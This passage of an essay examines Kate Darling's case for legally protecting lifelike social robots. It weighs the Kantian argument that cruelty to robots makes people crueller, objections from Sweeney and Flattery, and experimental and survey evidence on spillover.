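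Darling can reply that the law already protects things without feelings if people care about them enough. Grommé and colleagues mention a New Zealand act of 2017 that recognises the Whanganui River and its tributaries as an "indivisible and living whole", in keeping with Māori beliefs. A river is no more sentient than a Pleo, a robotic toy dinosaur, but the two cases are very different. The act also settled claims over the river and gave legal form to a whole people's beliefs about it, and few owners of robotic pets could cite anything comparable.

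Darling would say the objection doesn't weaken the prediction, since people respond to a whimper whether or not there is pain behind it. She makes the point most fully in *Do we love robots more than animals?*, her 2022 essay for the RSPCA, a British animal welfare charity. She quotes Judith Donath, who asks why anyone would play fetch with a robot dog when the whole point of the game is that the dog enjoys it. Darling answers that people already enjoy playing fetch with robot dogs, and a wagging tail may be all they need.

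In the same essay, though, she grants that most people, when asked, would name the capacity to feel as the main difference between animals and machines. This matters more than she allows. Someone who throws a ball for a robot is reacting in the moment, but a legislator or a voter is asked for an answer and has time to think about it. The Lift participants wouldn't hit a Pleo, but most of them then said that a law against it would be ridiculous. People can keep having both reactions for a long time, and while they do, attachment to robots will not lead to legislation.

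### Robots as fictional characters

The philosopher Paula Sweeney explains the attachment differently. In 2021 she criticised the argument that our emotional reactions to social robots, and our ability to form relationships with them, should lead us to grant them moral or legal rights. In her account, which she calls "fictional dualism", a social robot is a machine overlaid with a character that its users imagine. Their feelings are real, but they resemble what an audience feels for a character in a film. A viewer can cry when a character dies without believing that anyone has died or that the scriptwriter should be punished.

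People can care what happens to a character without believing it is real, and they can respond to a robot in the same way. This explains much of what happened in Geneva, where people giggled while protesting on the Pleos' behalf. It also explains how a person can know exactly how a robot works and still feel sorry for it.

Sweeney's account weakens the justification more than the objection from suffering does. Johnson and Verdicchio leave open the possibility that attachment to a robot is a relationship of some kind, which a legislator might respect for the owner's sake. If the other party is imaginary, it is much harder to treat the owner's feeling as a sign that the robot deserves anything. The owner's distress would still count, but so does a reader's distress when an author kills off a favourite character, and legislators don't protect readers from that.

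Her account weakens the prediction less than it seems to. People do campaign for laws about fiction when they think it will corrupt someone, as they have with violent video games and pornography. Darling herself mentions both, and says that many people still see them as red flags even though the evidence of harm is inconclusive. So even a public that regarded robots as fictional might want to ban certain ways of treating them.

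Darling could also question how well the comparison with films fits. Selinger pointed out in their conversation that robots, unlike characters in a game, are physically present and interact with people off-screen. According to Darling, more than 80 per cent of Roombas have names, and some owners turn down a new replacement because they want their own Roomba repaired and returned. Soldiers have reportedly risked their lives to save robots. Film characters don't usually prompt such behaviour. But a soldier may rescue a bomb-disposal robot because it will protect the team later, and an owner who sends in a Roomba named "Meryl Sweep" for repair may enjoy the joke as much as the vacuum cleaner.

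### What the public says it wants

The prediction is about public demand, for which there is some evidence from surveys. The 2020 survey *Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* asked 1,270 people online about eleven possible rights. Most of the rights were unpopular, but respondents favoured protection from cruel treatment. They also became more favourable to rights after reading about other non-humans that have them, or after reading corrections of common misconceptions. This is encouraging for Darling, because it suggests that some opponents could be persuaded. However, the questions were about future autonomous electronic agents, and respondents may have pictured something far more capable than a Pleo. It is also easy to oppose cruelty in a survey, where respondents did not have to decide whether the police should intervene when someone destroys their own robot.

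Respondents in the study that Yang, Ma and colleagues published in 2026 were less supportive of legal protection than earlier respondents, even though they had just watched someone abuse a robot, which should, if anything, have increased support. Some would support a law only if robots became sentient. Their support doesn't count towards Darling's prediction, which concerns robots that feel nothing, and it fits the idea that legal protection requires the capacity to suffer.

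The 2026 answers also fit poorly with a study that Darling cites in her RSPCA essay. In 2019 Yon Soo Park and Benjamin Valentino found that Americans in favour of government health assistance were over 80 per cent more likely to support animal rights than those who opposed it, after controlling for political ideology. Support for animals also went with support for immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. If support for protecting robots were simply an extension of support for protecting animals, one would expect the same people to be the first to favour it. Yet in the 2026 study, among viewers of the humanlike robots, the more traditionally minded supported protection with fewer conditions.

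### Darling's position since 2021

Selinger asked Darling about her early argument that the law should protect robots so that people do not become crueller to each other. She replied that "we just don't have the empirical answers yet" on whether cruelty to robots spreads to people. She still predicted that violence towards some lifelike robots will make people uncomfortable and that they will pass laws to prevent it. Selinger then asked if the laws would depend on arbitrary triggers, such as whether people find a robot cute. He suggested that Marty, a googly-eyed supermarket robot that shoppers dislike, would presumably get no protection. "Yes, exactly," Darling answered, but she added, "I'm not saying it's the best path."

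By 2021 she was still making the prediction but not the recommendation. Grommé and colleagues read the book as somewhat warmer, suggesting that we accept our tendency to regulate on the basis of empathy, despite its flaws. The RSPCA essay falls in between. She doesn't want people to stop empathising with robots, because she sees a person who refuses to destroy a Pleo as someone whose first instinct is to be kind. She recommends letting that instinct guide us, with enough awareness to apply it properly, but does not call for a law.

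Darling does call for better treatment of animals. People kill an estimated one trillion fish a year and show little interest in whether fish feel pain, while many would rather save a robot dinosaur than a slug. She hopes the absurdity of this will embarrass people into taking animal suffering more seriously. This is a good argument, but it is awkward for her original proposal, because a legislature that protected robot dinosaurs without improving the treatment of fish and slugs would add to the inconsistency she wants people to confront.

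A later Freethink profile, *Meet MIT's Kate Darling*, still presents animals as her preferred model for robots. She also now works more closely with people who build robots. A speaker biography for the Robotics Summit describes her as a research scientist at MIT who leads the Ethics & Society team at the Boston Dynamics AI Institute, since renamed the Robotics and AI Institute. Its founder, Marc Raibert, also founded Boston Dynamics, whose engineers upset many viewers by kicking the company's robots. In 2021, Darling told Selinger that she didn't think Boston Dynamics truly understood how powerfully people relate to its machines.

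## Whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller

Darling argues for protecting robots mainly because cruelty to them might make people crueller to each other. Her argument comes from Immanuel Kant, who gave a similar reason for being kind to animals.

### Kant's dog and Darling's toddler

Kant held that people have no duties to animals. He accepted that animals can feel, but he thought moral status required rational autonomy, the ability to govern oneself by reason, which he believed animals lack. He still objected to a man shooting his dog because it is too old to work. In Kant's view, the man does not wrong the dog, but he damages the humanity in himself that he owes to other people, because "he who is cruel to animals becomes hard also in his dealings with men". His duty concerning the dog is therefore an indirect duty, which he owes to mankind.

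In her 2012 article, Darling says that this argument "logically extends" to robotic companions. In her example, a toddler who kicks a robotic pet might go on to kick a cat. A parent can easily correct the child at home, where the parent controls both the robot and the child. She suggests that a law would set the same standard more widely, and might keep children from seeing older ones "torturing" a robot like their own on the playground. She thinks something similar may be true of adults, since they too may subconsciously confuse lifelike things with living ones.

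The toddler is the easiest case for Darling, because he may not know that the robot feels nothing. But adults who kick a Pleo know this, and a criminal law would mostly apply to them.

The philosopher Tobias Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023), gives the argument its clearest form. It concerns "sentient-like" robots, which look and behave as if they could feel:

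1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become likelier to treat humans badly.
2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them likelier to treat humans badly.
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

Flattery assumes the second premise without arguing for it, and treats it as a duty that other considerations can outweigh. The first is an empirical claim, and the argument depends on it. He thinks it would be true because lifelike robots trigger some of the same moral reactions as people do. Someone who keeps suppressing those reactions may weaken them, including when dealing with people. Darling's experiments with Pleos and Hexbugs support the claim that robots trigger the reactions. They don't test whether suppressing the reactions weakens them, or whether any weakening extends to people.

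### Abused animals and abused children

Sweeney says Darling's evidence for the link includes American laws on reporting abuse. *Cross-Reporting Laws for Child Abuse and Animal Abuse* (Bishop, 2021) explains that some require child protection workers to report suspected animal abuse, and vice versa. These laws respond to what campaigners call "The Link", a correlation between violence towards animals and violence towards people. The Animal Legal Defense Fund's *2024 U.S. Animal Protection Laws State Rankings* counted only 15 states, plus the District of Columbia, that require or explicitly permit such reports.

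Sweeney (2022), in *Why Indirect Harms do not Support Social Robot Rights*, replies that a correlation between hurting animals and hurting humans does not show that one causes the other. People who do both may do so because of something else, such as a general tendency towards aggression. She thinks the argument is even harder to extend to robots, because we believe that an animal's cries come from pain and know that a robot's do not.

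The reporting laws would make sense even if Sweeney is right. A social worker who finds a beaten dog has good reason to check on the children, whichever violence came first and whatever caused it. If people who beat robots were more likely to beat children, a similar rule for robots might be sensible. That alone would not justify a ban on beating robots, since the ban might leave the person just as dangerous. Some people already treat robot abuse as a warning sign. In the 2026 study by Yang and colleagues, the less progressive viewers tended to reason about the abuser's character.

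Flattery grants that research has not shown that cruelty to animals causes cruelty to people, but notes that it has not ruled this out. He accepts that a lack of empathy may explain both kinds of cruelty in some cases, but doubts that it does in all. Even where it does, he thinks continued abuse could entrench the lack of empathy. This is plausible, and it would be a reason to stop such a person from abusing animals, but nobody has shown that abusing robots has this effect.

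### Knowing that a robot feels nothing

Flattery has a better answer to Sweeney's point about belief. Viewers were upset to see a Boston Dynamics employee kick the robot dog Spot, even though they did not think Spot could suffer. Flattery concludes that people's moral reactions depend more on how something behaves than on what they believe about it. If so, adults who know that a robot feels nothing may still be affected by abusing it.

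Sweeney thinks the belief still makes a large difference to the person doing the hitting. She imagines a robot built to teach self-defence. A student could learn techniques on it, but fighting a human would feel entirely different, partly because the robot has no warmth, sweat or blood and partly because a human can be hurt. In her view, we have more reason to fear someone who thoughtlessly kills an insect than someone who needlessly damages a robot.

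Both of them could be right. A man may wince when he sees someone kick Spot and also have a separate, much stronger inhibition against kicking a person. Surgeons overcome their reluctance to cut into flesh, but presumably few become more willing to stab anyone. Flattery's argument requires the habit to spread beyond the setting in which people learn it, and their reactions to a single video cannot show that it does.

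The evidence on children is mixed. The AI researcher David Levy argued in 2009 that children who see their parents scream at a robot or hit it might decide that people can be treated that way too. Sweeney answers that children also see their parents hit a crashed laptop, and nobody worries about that. She cites a 2021 study by Hiniker and colleagues, which suggested that conversational habits children practise with artificial agents do not carry over to people. But Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, describe a study that followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. The aggressive tone children used when giving loud commands often carried over into conversations with family and friends. One parent said that their son shouted when ignored because he expected people to respond to shouting as Google did. The sample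 is small, though, and children also shout at their parents for reasons unrelated to voice assistants.

### Violent video games

Another comparison is with video games. Sweeney recalls that after American school shootings in the late 1990s, almost 200 articles claimed that shooting games made young people more likely to commit gun violence. She considers the evidence for this hopelessly weak. She adds that adolescents who play computer games, including violent ones, tend to have better mental health and to be closer to their families. That is also only a correlation, so by her own standard it does not show that the games benefit them.

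Flattery cites a 2020 resolution by the American Psychological Association, which associates violent games with more aggressive behaviour and less empathy, though he notes that at least one study found no such link. He also points out that no ethics board would approve an experiment to see whether players with the means and opportunity assault someone. It is therefore not very surprising that researchers have found no conclusive link to real violence, but the lack of such experiments is not evidence that a link exists.

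Experiments that randomly assign people to play a violent game can show that it causes small changes in aggression soon afterwards. Research on animal abuse can cover far more serious violence, but because researchers cannot assign people to beat dogs, it mostly shows that the same people are violent to animals and to humans, not that one leads to the other.

Neither video games nor animal abuse is a close comparison for cruelty to robots. Gamers, like people who smash robots, know that nobody is being hurt, but their victims are on a screen. Animals have bodies and react to a blow, as robots can, but they also feel it, and their abusers generally know that. Flattery gives more weight to the animal research because he thinks appearance and behaviour matter more than belief. Someone who agrees with Sweeney about the importance of belief should give more weight to the research on games.

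Darling hasn't settled whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller. In *Robots are already with us*, a 2023 BBC Science Focus article, she recalls a man asking her whether a colleague's verbal abuse of an office chatbot was a matter for human resources. "The truth is, we don't know," she writes. She says that people often seem to compartmentalise, since playing Grand Theft Auto doesn't make her try to run people over in the car park, but she wonders whether a robot's body changes this.

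Sweeney considers it conceivable that abusing robots could make people kinder by letting them work off their anger. Guingrich and Graziano call this "relief" and contrast it with "practice", in which people repeat with humans what they have done with machines. They discuss the designer Luria, who made a cushion that vibrates when someone sticks sharp tools into it and has proposed that people throw knives at a humanlike robot that responds to pain. They are sceptical, because research on catharsis suggests that venting anger does not reduce later aggression and can increase it. This research counts against relief, but it is only indirect evidence for practice, since most of it does not involve robots.

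### Experiments on spillover

In 2023 Flattery knew of no study showing that mistreating robots causes people to mistreat humans, and he noted that Darling had acknowledged this too. Researchers have since run several experiments on spillover, which in Darling's argument means that how someone treats robots changes how they treat people or animals. The main experiments used chatbots or simple game-playing programs instead of physical robots, and only one of them told participants to be unpleasant.

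In *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024), Tey, Mazar and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,261 people. Participants worked with a partner for two and a half minutes to think up a funny caption for a photo. The partner was always the language model GPT-4, but half the participants thought it was a person called Alex. All participants then rated a caption that they believed another participant had written. Those who knew they had worked with an AI rated it 0.21 to 0.24 standard deviations lower. They had also been more demanding with their partner, though not significantly less polite. No one worked alone, so working with the AI may have made people harsher, or working with "Alex" may have made them more generous. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasts.

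Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, had 4,171 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by being selfish but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Participants played ten rounds with a program they had been told was either a bot or a human, then ten more with a real person. Those who thought they had played a bot cooperated less with the real person. Their odds of cooperating were about half the other group's in the first experiment (odds ratio 0.48) and about a quarter lower in the second (0.74). In the first experiment they were also more likely to suspect that the real person was a bot, which may explain part of the difference. The effect was smaller in the second experiment, which largely removed this problem.

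These results support Darling's case less than they seem to. Harrell and Traeger controlled for how participants had played in the first ten rounds, so they measured the effect of having a bot as a partner, separate from how badly participants had treated it. Kant's argument, however, is about the effect of a person's own conduct. People also cooperated more with the real person if the program they had played with before had always cooperated, or had copied their last move, than if it had played at random.

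Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) ran the closest test of Kant's claim. In *How Human is AI?*, they randomly assigned people to treat ChatGPT in different ways while working with it on two tasks. Some participants blamed it, telling it that it should be ashamed of its answers. Others praised it, expressed anger or stayed neutral. Afterwards, all of them wrote an email to an imagined subordinate, Jamie, who had forgotten an important product test. Across 151 emails, those from people who had blamed ChatGPT scored higher for hostility than those from people who had praised it (2.08 against 1.21).

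But the researchers report no difference between either group and the neutral one, so praise may have made people kinder without blame making anyone harsher. They also report no effect of expressing anger, though one might expect anger to carry over at least as easily as blame. Jamie was imaginary, and participants wrote the emails in the same session, so they may still have been thinking of the reproachful phrases.

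Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, review the wider research on what they call "norm leakage" from chatbots to people. Most of the effects they describe are short-term, and they say it remains unclear whether the effects last or how large they are in the real world. This seriously limits how far the research can support Darling, because Flattery's first premise concerns people who regularly mistreat robots and become worse as a result. The experiments measured what people did a few minutes after a single session, and none involved hitting a robot.

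Abuse might also affect the people who watch it. Taeshik Gong of Hanyang University studied customers who see someone else mistreat a service robot and found two opposing tendencies, according to van der Hoeven's *When Robots Are Mistreated*. Witnesses may imitate the rudeness, or they may feel empathy and treat the robot well. The first tendency gives some support to Levy's worry about bad examples, but only for the treatment of robots. In Times Higher Education's *Revealing Psychological Pathways Shaping Behavior of Customer Witnessing Robot Mistreatment*, Gong also raises the possibility that customers go on to mistreat human staff.

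### Rights for our own sake

Some philosophers more sympathetic to robot rights object to the argument for a different reason. David Gunkel complains that Darling's proposal protects robots for our sake and so "instrumentalizes others". Mark Coeckelbergh thinks that moral consideration should depend at least partly on the well-being or status of whoever receives it. John-Stewart Gordon says the argument's "great weakness" is that it gives the robot itself no moral claim.

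Flattery replies that Gunkel and Coeckelbergh are rejecting the argument's starting point, which is that moral status depends on sentience and that robots aren't sentient. On those premises, there is no "other" for anyone to exploit. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh do reject them, but their objection is then to a theory of moral status, and it gives no reason to think that the argument fails on its own terms.

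The objection to the word "rights" is fair, because a ban on smashing Pleos need not give them any rights, just as a law against demolishing historic houses doesn't give rights to the houses. But Darling had already replaced the word with "protection" in her title.

### Building fewer lifelike robots

Flattery's own objection is harder to answer. If lifelike robots endanger people by giving them something to practise cruelty on, it seems odd to build them and then pass laws to protect them. Companies can choose not to make robots that whimper, whereas Kant was writing about animals, which already existed. Flattery therefore proposes a principle he calls "Minimize Sentient Appearance", under which designers should make robots seem as little like sentient beings as possible, other things being equal. He thinks supporters of the Kantian argument should by default prefer this to robot rights,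 because it reduces the danger more effectively and avoids a new and contentious kind of law.

The principle requires more than honesty about what a robot is. A transparent panel showing the circuits might stop an owner from believing that the robot is alive, but it would not stop him from reacting to its cries. Flattery concerns reactions that people cannot help having, so the principle does not forbid every machine that people might grow fond of. Owners have treated Roombas as pets, and in the 1970s people did the same with rocks.

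PsyPost's *Assimilation-induced dehumanization* describes five main experiments by Kim and McGill with humanoid robots and customer service chatbots, the first of which had 195 participants. According to LSE's *How friendly AI makes us treat real people worse*, people who see human qualities in AI may come to see real humans as more like machines and less deserving of care. If this is right, designers have a further reason for caution, because a lifelike robot could do harm even if everyone treated it kindly, and a law against cruelty would not prevent that harm.

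Flattery allows exceptions where lifelike features do enough good, as they might in healthcare. Paro is an obvious candidate because its appeal to dementia patients depends on its resemblance to a living animal. Sweeney worries that legal protection would get in the way of such uses. Flattery also considers it possible that some robots might teach people to be kinder, if practice can strengthen kindness as well as cruelty. But the case for a particular robot then depends on what it does for its users, and a manufacturer would have little justification for adding a whimper to a toy only to increase sales.

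### Why a moral reason is not enough for a criminal law

If cruelty to robots makes people slightly crueller to each other, they have a moral reason to avoid it, but people have moral reasons to avoid many things that are legal. Flattery notes that banning everything that makes people more likely to treat others badly would mean banning having more than a drink or two, and perhaps stressful jobs such as policing. He replies that the argument for protecting robots applies only to some robots, and that deciding how much morality to legislate is difficult for everyone. Both points are fair, but neither gives a legislator a reason to ban robot abuse while allowing drinking. Most countries let adults drink and punish them if they drive drunk or hit someone. The law could likewise let people smash their own Pleos and punish them if they attack a person.

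Sweeney appeals to John Stuart Mill's principle that the state may restrict people's freedom only to prevent harm to others. She points out that a parent may legally teach a child to destroy teddy bears in sacrificial ceremonies, although this is not good parenting. Criminal law is the most extreme of many forms of disapproval. In Darling's example of a toddler kicking a robot, the parents can stop him without the police.

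Mill's principle would not rule out a ban if abusing robots led to violence, because that would be harm to others. But the law would be punishing people for harm they had not done and might never do. Legislators accept this for drunk driving, where the danger is large and well measured. For robots, the best evidence is three experiments in which people rated a joke lower, cooperated less in a game or wrote a harsher email. Two of the three found effects from simply interacting with a machine, so if they justified a ban, it would have to apply to ordinary chatbots first.
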